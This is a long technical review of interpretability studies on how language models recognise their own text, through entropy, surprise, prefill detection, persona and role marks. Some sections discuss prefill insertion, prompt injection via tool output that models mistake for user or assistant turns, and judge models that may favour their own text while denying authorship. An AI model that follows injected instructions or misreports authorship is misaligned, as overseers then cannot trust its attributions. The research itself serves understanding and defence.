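Entropy measures how uncertain the model is before a token appears, and surprise measures how improbable the model's prediction made that token. The average surprise over a text carries the same information as its perplexity. When a model samples from its own unaltered probabilities, surprise equals entropy on average. If surprise is consistently higher than entropy over a long text, the text probably came from another source.

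### Lower entropy on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey had five chat models answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work or what causes earthquakes. The models were Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, Gemma-2-27B-it, DeepSeek-67B-Chat and Yi-1.5-34B-Chat. Each model then read all the answers in its own assistant turn and had the lowest entropy on the ones it had written. If one model's answers had been easier to predict in general, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

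A text is on average least surprising to the model that sampled it, a mathematical fact that requires no recognition. That fact does not guarantee this result, because it compares different models' surprise at the same text, whereas this experiment compares one model's entropy on different texts. A useful check is that the base model, Llama-3.1-70B, had about the same entropy when reading the chat model's answers as when reading the other models' answers.

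The size of the effect depends on the model's size. In models with about 2 billion parameters (Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct), entropy was about the same on their own text as on other models' text, or slightly higher. The gap grew with each size class and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion parameters. Each class contained only two or three models, so differences between model families could explain some of the trend.

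The difference in entropy is much larger between Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's own chat replies, which have a median of 0.02 nats, and web pages, which have a median of 1.74. But web pages also differ from chat replies in subject, style and format, so the gap between models answering the same questions is the better estimate of the effect of authorship.

G. and Lindsey measured OLMo-3 32B at four stages of training to find out when the gap arises. The base model had essentially the same entropy on its own text as on other models' text. After supervised fine-tuning, its entropy was lower on its own text, but only when the text was in the assistant's turn. In the user's turn, or without a chat format, it was higher. The next stage, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, produced the gap in all three formats. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then widened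 it.

Supervised fine-tuning and training on answer pairs both use texts prepared in advance, so a model can develop this gap without training on its own output. G. and Lindsey suggest that the effect may reinforce itself. Training on assistant replies makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn, so more of what it writes is unsurprising to it. Unsurprising input then lowers its entropy further. They don't test this explanation. They also used simple questions, so the results don't show how entropy behaves in a coding session, where the model's own text alternates with files and tool outputs.

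### Surprise changes entropy when steered

An observer who sees low entropy can guess that the model is reading its own text. To find out what lowers the entropy, G. and Lindsey sorted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's activations into bins by the surprise of the token the model had just read, then averaged each bin. They did the same for the entropy of the next prediction and several related quantities. Each set of averages formed an ordered curve, so both surprise and entropy are easy to read from the activations.

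Only surprise had much effect when they steered with it. They moved activations in layers 0 to 39 towards the average for a particular level of surprise. Steering towards high surprise raised the entropy of the model's predictions, and steering towards low surprise lowered it. From the lowest level to the highest, entropy changed by roughly as much as surprise did.

Steering along the entropy curve, whose bins ran from 0 to 0.93 nats, changed the model's actual entropy by only 0.04 nats on chat text and 0.06 on web text. If these activations set the model's entropy, the change would have been close to 0.93. The model therefore seems to contain a readable record of its own uncertainty that has little influence on that uncertainty. However, some of the difference between the two experiments could come from the narrower range of layers used for entropy steering, which covered only layers 4 to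 20.

G. and Lindsey also measured the link between surprise and entropy without steering. They gave the model a fixed context, appended one token of known surprise S, and recorded how far the entropy moved from its previous value H. The relation was roughly linear:

ΔH/H ≈ a·(S − H)/H + β

The slope a was similar for the base model on web text, the chat model on web text and the chat model in a conversation. The constant β was close to zero for both models on web text but strongly negative in the conversation. For example, if a = 0.5, H = 1 and a token is somewhat more surprising than expected, with S = 1.4, entropy rises by 20% when β = 0 but falls by 10% when β = −0.3. However, the token appended in the chat condition was always the first token of a reply. Entropy might fall there because the opening word settles how the reply will go, and the same drop might not occur in the middle of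 a reply.

None of this requires the model to represent "I wrote this". If unsurprising tokens lower entropy, any text the model predicts well will tend to lower it, including the model's own. But another result suggests that the chat model does process its own text differently. The directions that tracked surprise and entropy mostly resembled the base model's when the chat model read web pages, but not when it read its own replies. The directions also changed when G. and Lindsey replaced those replies with ones from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, keeping the model and chat format the same. A probe for surprise trained on text the model didn't write may therefore fail on the model's own.

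### A topic settled before the answer

Surprise builds up token by token, but a model can also prepare the content of a whole reply in advance. G. and Lindsey wrote eight vague prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each. In every domain, the chat model chose its most common topic more often than the base model did and named fewer topics in total.

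This concentration doesn't show when the model settles on a topic, since the model could do so only on reaching the word "haggis". The effect of a prefill is more informative. The researchers paired specific prompts with vague ones and, as in the haggis example, took each prefill from the opening of the model's answer to the specific prompt. The chat model's entropy over the following text, up to token 300, was higher when the prefill followed the vague prompt than when it followed the specific one. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the figure, section heading and abstract all match the result given here. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because a prefill narrows down a question that the model would otherwise have left open.

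To find out how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct reports a prefill, G. and Lindsey told it there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its response. They asked it to answer the question, analyse its answer and then give a verdict on whether the beginning was prefilled. They then edited what the model could attend to when it gave the verdict.

The edit works on the attention part of each layer, which stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. At each later token, the model compares that token's query with the stored keys to determine how much of each value to read in. Because the paired prompts had the same number of tokens, the researchers could replace the stored keys and values of one prompt with those of its partner, position by position, while leaving the reply itself unchanged.

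In five domains, short prefills led the model to report a prefill with probabilities between 0.56 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the stored states of the vague prompt with those of the specific prompt, so that "Haggis is" followed the states of a request to describe haggis. The probability of reporting a prefill fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

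They also ran the edit in reverse. After the model answered a vague prompt freely, they replaced the prompt's states with those of a specific prompt on another topic. In all eight domains, this edit could make the model report a prefill that had never happened. It worked in five domains when it began at the first token of the reply, and in the other three only when it began later.

Editing the prompt's states after the model had finished its answer changed the verdict. The model must therefore make at least part of the comparison just before giving its verdict, instead of relying only on a mismatch detected while reading.

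To test whether the comparison runs through surprise, G. and Lindsey computed each layer's attention output twice, once with the original states and once with the replacements. They split the difference into two parts:

δ = δₛ + δₒ

where δₛ lies within the directions that track surprise and entropy, and δₒ is at right angles to all of them. Adding δₛ alone left the verdict unchanged. Adding δₒ alone had the full effect of the edit. The information that changes the verdict therefore lies outside the surprise directions they found, although the model could represent surprise in other ways that their averages missed.

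It is less certain that this information is an intention. The states of the user's prompt contain the user's question as well as any answer the model had planned. After the edit, those states in effect contain a request to describe haggis, and an answer that begins "Haggis is" fits it. The model could reach its verdict by checking the answer against the question, without recalling any plan. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on the states of the prompt, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

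### Intentions injected into Claude

Lindsey's "bread" experiment on Claude Opus 4.1 comes closer to separating surprise from remembered intention. He left the prompt unchanged and added the concept matching the prefilled word to the model's activations on the sentence it was responding to. This led the model to accept the word as intended.

To represent each concept, he took the model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words, so the result represents something like being about to talk about bread. He tested 50 pairs of sentences and words and counted how often the model called its answer an accident.

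Three controls narrow the explanation. Adding a concept unrelated to the prefilled word did not have the same effect, so the model wasn't just confused by the interference. Adding the right concept after the prefill, while the user was asking about it, didn't have that effect either. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence word for word, to make sure the injected concept hadn't replaced the text.

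The model could still be recomputing what it would have said, using a sentence whose meaning the injection had shifted towards bread. Copying the sentence correctly shows that its words are intact, but the injection could have changed their associations. Lindsey describes recalling an earlier prediction and recomputing one as two ends of a spectrum, and his results point towards recall without proving it.

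The scoring also somewhat favours acceptance. In the "bread" example, the model first claimed it had meant the word, gave a far-fetched reason and then backed away from it. Lindsey did not count such replies as calling the word an accident.

Among the Claude models Lindsey tested, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many others showed a smaller one. In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best slightly past the middle of the network. Lindsey also tested a related ability by injecting a concept and asking the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The model named the concept in about 20% of trials, and did best when the injection was about two thirds of the way through the network. Because the two abilities peaked at different depths, they probably use different mechanisms.

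*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated that second test on large open-weight models. The models could detect that something was unusual even when they couldn't reliably identify it, and they often named a common, concrete word that nobody had injected. Detecting that something is unusual can't explain why Opus 4.1 accepted "bread", because its acceptance depended on which concept Lindsey had added. Lindsey suggests that, in the prefill case, some attention heads compare the word that appeared with the word the earlier activations had prepared.

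### How often models notice a prefill

An ability that appears under injection may matter little in ordinary use. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models notice inserted text when their activations have not been edited. They started with 1,527 trivial choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept those on which a model gave the same answer to all seven wordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

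The researchers then inserted text that argued for the option the model normally rejected. They placed it as the start of the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or a complete earlier reply. In the main experiment, the tested model had written this text itself when instructed to argue for that option, so the test resembled the haggis prefill. Afterwards, they asked the model whether all of the earlier content was its own and required an immediate one-word answer.

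A model detects a prefill if it reports that some of the text wasn't its own. It resists a prefill if it ends up with a position other than the one the inserted text argued for. The two outcomes were scored separately, and the table shows how often Opus 4.5 did each.

| | Reasoning | Start of answer | Earlier reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected the prefill | 34% | 35% | 9% |
| Detected it but went along with it | 11% | 28% | 4% |
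| Resisted without detecting it | 25% | 12% | 28% |
| Detected it when the text imitated the model's usual answers | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.5 never flagged a reply that was entirely its own, so even the 9% is real detection. The rates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a comparison of wordings, letting the model reason before its verdict raised its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning from 72% to 96%. Even without reasoning first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of inserted reasoning and 66% of inserted answer openings, far more than Opus 4.5, and it wrongly flagged at most 4% of its own replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 reported almost no prefills.

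The last row of the table shows how much detection depends on style. Wang and colleagues gave the model five of its ordinary answers to imitate when it wrote the text for insertion. Opus 4.5 then almost stopped noticing the text, even though the text still supported the option that the model rejected. Having another model rephrase the text multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and by 22.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash.

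Resistance depended mainly on which option the inserted text supported. When the text argued against the model's preference instead of for it, Opus 4.5's odds of resisting were 32 times higher, but its odds of detecting the insertion were only 1.7 times higher. On questions with higher stakes, such as whether the model would endorse seeking power, Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the inserted reasoning, up from 49%, while its balanced accuracy at detecting it fell from 67% to 53%. A model can therefore return to its own position without attributing the text to anyone else. In these cases, the model often described the inserted argument as its own mistake.

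This differs from the results on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose verdict changed completely with the states of the prompt. When the style was right, a conflict with Opus 4.5's usual preference rarely changed its verdict. The tasks may explain the difference, since an answer about haggis is odd when the prompt's states point to another food, but a case for blockbuster games is a sensible answer to a question about games. Llama also analysed its answer before giving a verdict, which Opus 4.5 could not do in the main experiment.

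Models' explanations of their verdicts don't establish which cue they used. Opus 4.5's explanations of its verdicts on inserted reasoning mentioned an unusual structure in 97% of cases, mostly the visible tag that opened the reasoning. But the examples of its own untampered replies in this condition contain the same kind of tag, and it flagged none of those as inserted. In one of G. and Lindsey's transcripts, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct justified a correct verdict by calling its first sentence "a bit more poetic" than usual, after being instructed to look for changes of style.

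On coding tasks, other cues affect whether models recognize their own work. Wang and colleagues showed models transcripts from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and asked whether they had produced the assistant's turns. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to answer yes if the attempt had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 answered no for almost every transcript, including most of its own successful attempts. Opus 4.5 was the best at distinguishing its own transcripts from others', but it mentioned hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to GPT-5.2's messages, and attribution rates changed when the researchers removed the tags. An agent reviewing code may therefore deny having written a change because a test failed or because of a formatting tag.

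Models rarely mention a prefill unprompted. In a separate test of 14 models on fixed conversations, Claude Opus 4.6, when asked, distinguished replaced turns from original ones with an AUC of 0.80. When the user only asked the models to continue, they almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. A model's failure to mention a replacement is therefore weak evidence that it didn't notice one.

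### Which persona counts as "me"

The same language model can write as a librarian or a pirate, depending on its instructions. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* tests which of these texts Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labels as its own. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of about 30 news articles under each of 22 personas, then judged whether each summary was by "Me" or "Someone else".

Without a persona, the model put the probability that it had written its own summaries at 0.85 to 0.88 on average. It was about as confident about summaries by the base model, which suggests that it was recognising something it could have written, not the output of one particular version. For the personas, the probability ranged from 0.89 for the librarian to 0.05 for the pirate. The same parameters produced all of these texts, so "me" in the model's answers means something close to the default assistant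 character, and may not include a copy of the model with very different instructions.

The pattern follows entropy, but as a comparison between two readings of the same text. For a persona p, the study calculates

ΔHₚ = H(assistant reading p's text) − H(p reading p's text)

Across the 22 personas, the assistant claimed a persona's summaries less often when the gap between its entropy on the text and the persona's was larger (correlation −0.81). For example, if the assistant's entropy on a pirate summary were 2.0 nats and the pirate's 1.2, the gap would be 0.8, while a librarian's summary might give 1.1 and 1.0, a gap of 0.1. The distance between the assistant's and the persona's average activations at layer 5 of 80 predicted the claims slightly better (−0.88). Both measures may simply reflect how distinctive a persona is.

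The judge can have a persona too, and then the results become lopsided. As a pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries with probability 0.97. As a dragon, it claimed the pirate's with probability 0.30. Comparing the judge's entropy with the writer's doesn't explain this, because it works poorly for distinctive judges. A comparison with the assistant works better:

ΔH_A = H(assistant reading the text) − H(judge reading the text)

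On this account, the pirate claims a summary if it finds the text easier to predict than the assistant would, so it could also claim the dragon's exclamations. To check whether the assistant was special as a reference, the study replaced it with each of the 22 other personas in turn. The assistant was among the three best references for seven of the eight most distinctive judges, and no other persona did as well across them. It was a poor reference for judges that resemble it, such as the librarian, and the study found no reference that explains the default assistant's own judgements.

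*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* interprets this as a likelihood-ratio test, in which the model compares how probable the text would be if it had written it with how probable it would be if the default assistant had. In a separate observation consistent with this idea, the model's surprise over the first 20 tokens of a reply by a noir detective or a pirate captain was two to three times as high under ordinary assistant instructions as under the matching instructions. The difference shrank over the next several dozen tokens, as if the model were gradually inferring who was speaking.

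But the evidence is correlational. The study's rule predicted the claims of held-out judges with a correlation of 0.47, so it accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Nobody has shown that the model carries out this comparison internally.

### Predictable text that the model disclaims

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct does not claim authorship of a text merely because the text is predictable. Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence appeared many times in its training data, and its predictions on them have very low entropy, but the probability that it claimed to have written them was near zero.

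Low surprise therefore can't be enough for the model to claim authorship. It may still contribute, since the model could treat predictability as a sign of authorship unless it has a better explanation, such as knowing that Shakespeare wrote the lines. The persona study reports that the same model is good at naming famous authors from short excerpts, and found signs that it uses some of the same layers and token positions for this as for recognising itself. Similarly, a model reviewing code could predict common boilerplate almost perfectly but have no reason to regard it as its own.

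### Reconciling the findings on perplexity

Earlier studies disagree about whether predictability matters. Wataoka and colleagues (2024), cited by G. and Lindsey, found that models acting as judges prefer low-perplexity text whoever wrote it, and that this largely explains why they prefer their own. By contrast, Llama3-8b-Instruct's answers about authorship were barely related to perplexity.

G. and Lindsey propose that both findings are right because they concern different routes to recognition. A model could choose between two texts by how predictable each one is, but use a separate comparison when it states whether it wrote a text. Their experiment on prefills supports this, because the information that changed the model's verdict lay outside the surprise directions. If they are right, a model acting as a judge could sincerely deny having written a text and still favour it for being easy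 to predict. Asking a model whether it recognises its own work would then be a poor test of whether its grades are biased.

Reporting a prefill and judging a quoted summary both involve explicit statements, but they may rely on different mechanisms. Steering the same Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct along an entropy direction could make it claim or deny writing nearly every summary. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, about 90% of that effect came from the part of the direction that tracks a running average of entropy over the preceding text. So at least one kind of explicit authorship claim can be controlled through entropy, although steering this strong may have produced answers the model would not otherwise reach through entropy.

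This result also seems to conflict with the finding that steering along an entropy curve barely changed the model's output entropy. The two findings can both be true, because the experiments used different entropy directions and measured different outcomes. A direction may strongly affect whether the model outputs "Me" while barely changing its uncertainty about the next word.

Model size is another possible explanation. The gap in entropy between a model's own text and others' text is small in models with 8 billion parameters and largest at 70 billion, so Llama3-8b-Instruct may have had only a weak signal to use. In the 70B model, a probe for the running average of surprise correlated at up to 0.58 with the probability of claiming authorship, far above the correlations with perplexity in the smaller model. However, the 0.58 comes from a mixture of the model's own summaries and human ones,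 so any property that separates the two groups would correlate with the claims to some extent.

The separate-routes account is therefore well supported for reports of prefills but unproven for judgements about quoted text. A direct test would use one model and one set of texts for all three tasks: choosing the better text, saying who wrote it, and reporting a prefill. Removing the surprise directions during each task would show which answers depend on them.

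## Recognition through position in the conversation

Surprise and remembered intention both depend on which words appear. To isolate the effect of a text's position, an experimenter has to keep the words fixed and change only the turn they appear in.

Li and colleagues ran this experiment on 25 open-weight chat models with 7 to 320 billion parameters, from 14 developers. They tested whether a model represents a text differently when the text is in the assistant's turn, and whether that difference leads the model to label the text as its own.

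### The same words in three turns

The 150 texts are dull, and one describes a ledger page with three entries, grey lines in the margin and nothing on the back. Each text is 49 to 65 tokens long. Li and colleagues used 75 for fitting and tested on the other 75, which share no wording with the first set. Models from Chinese developers received the texts in Chinese, and the other models received them in English.

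In the main test, the text opens the conversation as an assistant, user or system message, and a user message follows. In a second arrangement, called natural order, a user first asks for a short description and the text comes next. The text, the follow-up message and the end of the prompt are identical token by token. Only the header and any formatting that the model's template adds to assistant messages change.

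Li and colleagues write the activation of a text in role r as

h ≈ c + 1[r = assistant]·u + ε

where c depends on the content, u is the role mark (they call it the self-index), and ε is the remainder. The bracket equals 1 in the assistant's turn and 0 elsewhere. If u makes up most of what depends on the role, the user and system versions of a text should lie close together, with the assistant version further away. They measure this with a ratio of distances between the three versions:

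R(assistant) = D(user, system) / average of D(assistant, user) and D(assistant, system)

Suppose the user and system versions are 2 apart, and each is 10 from the assistant version. The assistant's ratio is 2/10 = 0.2, and the user's is 10/6 ≈ 1.67. A layer carries the mark if the assistant has the smallest of the three ratios in at least 80% of the test texts. A model carries the mark if at least one layer past the first third of the network carries it, either on the text or at the position where the answer begins.

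Thirteen of the 25 models met this criterion. Qwen3.8-27B had the mark at all 64 layers and for every test text. Granite-4.1-30B barely met the criterion, with no mark in the last third of its layers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had the mark at every layer when measured where the answer begins, but at no layer when measured on the text itself.

Any two headers will produce somewhat different activations, so it matters whether the assistant's header has a larger effect than the others. Li and colleagues measured how much a model's next-token predictions changed when they moved a text between turns. In models without the mark, moving the text between the assistant's turn and the other two typically changed the predictions 0.46 times as much as moving it between the user and system turns. The ratio was 1.3 in models that carried the mark but didn't claim their turns, and 5.1 in models that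 carried the mark and did claim them.

The size of the mark should determine how much the predictions change. For a small difference δ between two last-layer activations, the divergence between the predictions is approximately

½ δᵀFδ

where F describes how sensitive the predictions are to a change in each direction. Doubling δ should therefore quadruple the divergence, which would give a slope of 2 on a logarithmic plot. Across the 25 models the slope was 1.57, with a 95% interval from 1.25 to 2.13, so the data are compatible with the prediction.

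In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the assistant and external versions also lasted through the text, and was 99% as large in the last third as in the first. Over the same span, the difference between the user and system versions fell to 50%. When Li and colleagues changed one ordinary word in a sentence before the text, such as "hospital" to "school", the resulting difference fell to 39%.

### From the mark to the answer "you"

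To test authorship claims, Li and colleagues asked models whether the previous message was written by the AI assistant ("you"), the user or the system. They varied which letter stood for which answer. A model passed if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for texts in the assistant's turn than for texts in either the user's or the system's turn.

Seven models passed the main test. The best, gpt-oss-120b, claimed authorship of 97% of the texts in its own turn and none of the others. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B also passed, although it claimed only 17% of the texts in its own turn, compared with at most 5% elsewhere. Only Qwen3.8-27B could do the task in a single pass, and most of the others had to reason first.

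All seven carried the role mark. Six other models carried it without claiming their own turns, and twelve did neither. If carrying the mark and passing the test were unrelated, the chance that all seven would fall among the 13 marked models is

C(13, 7) / C(25, 7) = 1,716 / 480,700 ≈ 0.004

This calculation treats the models as independent, but five of them are Qwen models and several others share a developer, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 0.004 suggests.

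Some dependence is also unavoidable, because a model can't answer differently for two turns unless its activations differ somewhere. But Li and colleagues looked for this difference in conversations where nobody asked about authorship, and found that models that can recognize their own turns represent them differently even then.

The strict separation also depends on how the answers are scored. Moonlight-16B-A3B gave "you" a probability of 0.66 in the assistant's turn and at most 0.59 elsewhere, and the probability was higher in the assistant's turn for 136 of the 150 texts. Moonlight counts as having no mark, but this small, very consistent response to position isn't counted as an exception because it falls short of the 10-point margin. If a layer needs only 70% of the texts to qualify, Moonlight does carry the mark, which suggests that its mark is weak rather than absent. Under that criterion,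 16 models carry the mark and the probability rises to 0.024.

The main test opens the conversation with an assistant message, which is unusual, and this order affects the results for some models. Gemma-4-31B neither carried the mark nor claimed its turns in that test. In natural order, it carried the mark at the start of its answer in 40 of 60 layers and recognised its turns without reasoning. Natural order is closer to a code review in the same conversation where the model wrote the code.

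Reasoning didn't make up for a missing mark. Eight unmarked models had a reasoning mode, and none labeled more than 8% of the texts in its own turn as its own. General ability didn't predict the result either, since the correlation with published scores on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, was 0.07.

### Removing and installing the mark

Next, Li and colleagues edited the activations. At each layer, they subtracted the activations of a text in the user's turn from those of the same text in the assistant's turn. They then used singular value decomposition to find the eight directions that captured most of these differences. If the columns of B are the eight directions, the edit is

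x becomes x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

where x is the activation they are editing and y is the activation at the same place when the text is in the other turn. With one direction, (1, 0), and activations x = (5, 2) and y = (1, 3), the result is (1, 2). It takes the value along the direction from y and keeps everything else from x.

Removal gives a text in the assistant's turn the values it would have in the user's turn, and installation does the opposite. Both edits covered the text, the tokens that close it, and the follow-up question, but not the role header or the position where the answer begins.

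The experiment covered seven configurations, each a model in one mode. The table gives the share of "you" answers without edits and how much of the gap between the two turns each edit closed.

| Model and mode | "You" in assistant's turn | "You" in user's turn | Removal | Installation | Removal, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0.80 | 0.04 | 100% | 65% | 2% |
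| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 0.97 | 0.00 | 99% | 71% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.00 | 99% | 60% | −6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 | 0.00 | 97% | 52% | −1% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 | 0.09 | 130% | 126% | 36% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 | 0.05 | 90% | 103% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 | 0.00 | 100% | 9% | −2% |

After removal, no configuration claimed more than 7% of the texts in its own turn. Installation made every configuration claim more of the user's messages, but the size of the effect varied widely. In GLM-5.3-Flash it closed only 9% of the gap, or about three extra claims per hundred messages. Editing 64 directions per layer instead of eight raised the share of the gap closed to 21%.

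If the researchers replaced every coordinate, removal would have to work, because the edited run would become almost the same as the run with a user message. The result is informative because replacing only eight directions per layer was enough. In a model with 64 layers, though, that makes 512 directions, a much larger edit than steering with a single vector.

Removing eight random directions per layer changed the rate of "you" by at most 0.15, while removing the fitted directions changed it by at least 0.17. The contrast is clear in the Qwen and gpt-oss models but less so in MiMo, where random removal closed over a third of the gap. With 64 random directions per layer, removal closed 8% to 68% of the gap, while installation closed at most 9%. Installation is therefore better evidence that the fitted directions carry the mark, since many rough edits can apparently make a model stop claiming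 a text, but making it claim one requires the right directions.

The edits covered the question as well as the text, so they might have replaced an answer that the model was already forming. More limited edits make this unlikely for Qwen3.8-27B and the gpt-oss models. In these models, editing worked mainly at the tokens that close the message, which come before the question, and mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, although the mark is still present in later layers. Llama3-8b-Instruct showed a similar pattern. The direction built from its own texts and human texts still predicted the answer in layers where removing it had no effect.

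The edits left unrelated abilities intact. When Li and colleagues asked for the last number in the message, or for the product of two numbers, every configuration answered correctly at least 93% of the time. In the Qwen and gpt-oss models, they swapped the values of user and system messages, which raised the rate of "you" by at most 10 percentage points.

### The secret game

A model that answers "you" more often after an edit may only have become biased toward that answer, regardless of who wrote the message. Li and colleagues therefore designed a task that depends on who wrote a message but doesn't include a question about authorship.

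The system message describes a game in which one player, the setter, thinks of a number and the other guesses it. In a later message, the writer says they are the setter and have chosen a number. Then the user tells the model to make its move. If the setter's message was in the assistant's turn, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead". If it was in the user's turn, the model should guess a number.

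The model has to work out whom "I" refers to in the announcement, then choose a move that follows from it. Neither correct reply contains "you" or "I wrote this", so a general push towards claiming authorship can't produce the right pattern of replies. If the same edits change the move, the mark also affects decisions that aren't about authorship. For example, a reviewer could treat a change differently depending on whose turn contains it, even if nobody asks who wrote it.

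Four models, one of them in two modes, could play the game reliably. Without edits, they almost always chose the correct role. The table shows by how many percentage points each edit changed the share of games in which the model acted as the setter. The two figures are for two versions of the system message. The second version also includes an instruction to answer questions that aren't moves in the game.

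| Model and mode | Removal | Installation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0 / 0 | +5 / +25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | −41 / −4 | 0 / 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −53 / −36 | +56 / +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | – / −100 | – / +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −8 / 0 | +52 / +66 |

Random directions changed these shares by at most 2 points. None of the 18 edits moved a model the wrong way, and 13 had a measurable effect. The clearest case is gpt-oss-120b, which acted as the setter in every game before the removal and in none after it.

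The other five edits had no effect. Removal stopped Qwen3.8-27B from claiming its own turns when it answered without reasoning, but the model still played the setter in every game. It must have had another way of identifying who had made the announcement. The unedited role header is a likely candidate, because later tokens can still attend to it. Li and colleagues use a lenient standard, counting a game as support if at least one of its two edits works. The results show that the mark can influence the move, but not that the move always depends on it.

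MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B and EXAONE-4.0.1-32B nearly always acted as the setter whichever turn contained the announcement, so there was nothing to edit. Their authorship claims were also weak.

### Formatting as part of the mark

Some templates add more than a role name to an assistant message. For example, Qwen3.8-27B's template inserts an empty reasoning block before each earlier reply. The reply's wording stays the same, but the model could use the block as a sign that it wrote the reply.

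When Li and colleagues left the block out and ran the model without reasoning, the mark remained on the text at only 9 of 64 layers, all in the first fifth of the network. The average probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10. By their criterion, the model no longer carried the mark. With reasoning on, the mark remained on the text at 51 layers, and the model still identified 63% of the texts in its turn as its own.

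The gpt-oss models depended less on such extra tokens. Hiding the two extra tokens from the model's attention reduced claims from 77% to 61% in gpt-oss-20b and from 97% to 94% in gpt-oss-120b.

All seven models that passed the main authorship test have templates that add something to assistant messages. Two models without such additions, phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B, have the mark but don't identify their turns as their own. Gemma-4-31B's template also adds nothing, but the model recognised its turns in natural order, so extra formatting isn't strictly necessary.

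Li and colleagues argue that formatting can't explain the mark, because installing the mark into a plain user message produces a claim of authorship. But the installed values come from a run that contained the formatting, so they may carry its effects. The experiment shows that the internal state is enough to produce the claim, whatever caused that state.

The same problem makes it harder to tell where the mark comes from. Qwen3.8-27B has it, while Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B, which have the same architecture, don't. Li and colleagues conjecture that models acquire it when developers train them as agents, because an agent has to distinguish its own records from everything else it reads. However, the two older models' templates, unlike Qwen3.8-27B's, add no reasoning block to earlier replies, which could explain part of the contrast. Training probably explains some of it too, since Qwen3.8-27B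 still claimed 63% of its turns without the block when it reasoned, compared with 0% and 2% for the older models.

For a deployed model, the formatting is part of the label the model normally sees, so software that strips reasoning blocks from a transcript could weaken that label without changing the wording of the model's reply.

### When style and turn disagree

Li and colleagues chose texts whose style doesn't suggest a particular author. A real reply sounds like an assistant, so its style conflicts with its role label when someone pastes it into another role's turn. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied this conflict in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* using role probes, classifiers that estimate from an activation which role the model assigns to a token.

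In ordinary conversations, roles and styles go together, so a probe trained on them could succeed by learning style. Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking 250 passages of web text for each model and wrapping every passage in the labels for the system, the user, the model's reasoning, the assistant and a tool. For a token with activation h, the probe gives role r the probability

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ·h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ·h + bₛ)

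where wᵣ and bᵣ are the weights it learns for that role, and the sum runs over all the roles. The researchers trained only on the passages, not on the labels themselves. They also added random filler so that passages in different roles sat equally far into the sequence. They accepted a probe only if it worked on new passages and could identify roles in real conversations, which it had never seen in training.

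They then took 200 conversations and had each tested model write the assistant's replies, so the text was the model's own. The table gives the average probabilities for these replies when they were in the assistant's turn and when the whole conversation was inside a tool's output.

| Model | "Assistant", correct turn | "Assistant", tool output | "Tool", tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.8% | 85.1% | 12.4% |
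| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0% | 93.4% | 4.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 99.8% | 97.6% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 92.7% | 90.4% | 7.2% |

The tool label made little difference. Text in a user's style behaved similarly, keeping an average "user" probability of 76% to 88% inside tool output. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models represent sounding like a role and having that role's label as the same thing, and that style outweighs the label when the two conflict.

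The probes can't establish a claim that strong. Because they were trained on identical passages, style couldn't help them succeed in training, but they could still respond to style afterwards. A direction that separates labels on web text may also overlap with a separate representation of how assistants write. Ye and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that by "the same" they mean overlapping projections.

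gpt-oss-20b was much more likely to follow an instruction in a tool's output if the probe attributed that instruction to the user, even among instructions with the same stated source. So the probes detect something relevant to the model's behaviour, but the correlation doesn't show that a single feature represents both style and label.

The results may seem to contradict Li and colleagues, who tested the same gpt-oss models and found that their claims followed the turn almost perfectly. Both findings are possible if a probe's score is the sum of a contribution from the content and one from the label:

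w·h = w·c + w·u

Suppose the assistant's label adds 2 to the score, neutral text adds 0 and assistant-like text adds 6. Neutral text scores 2 in the assistant's turn and 0 elsewhere, so whether it looks like the assistant's depends on the label. Assistant-like text scores 8 in the assistant's turn and 6 elsewhere, so it looks like the assistant's wherever it appears.

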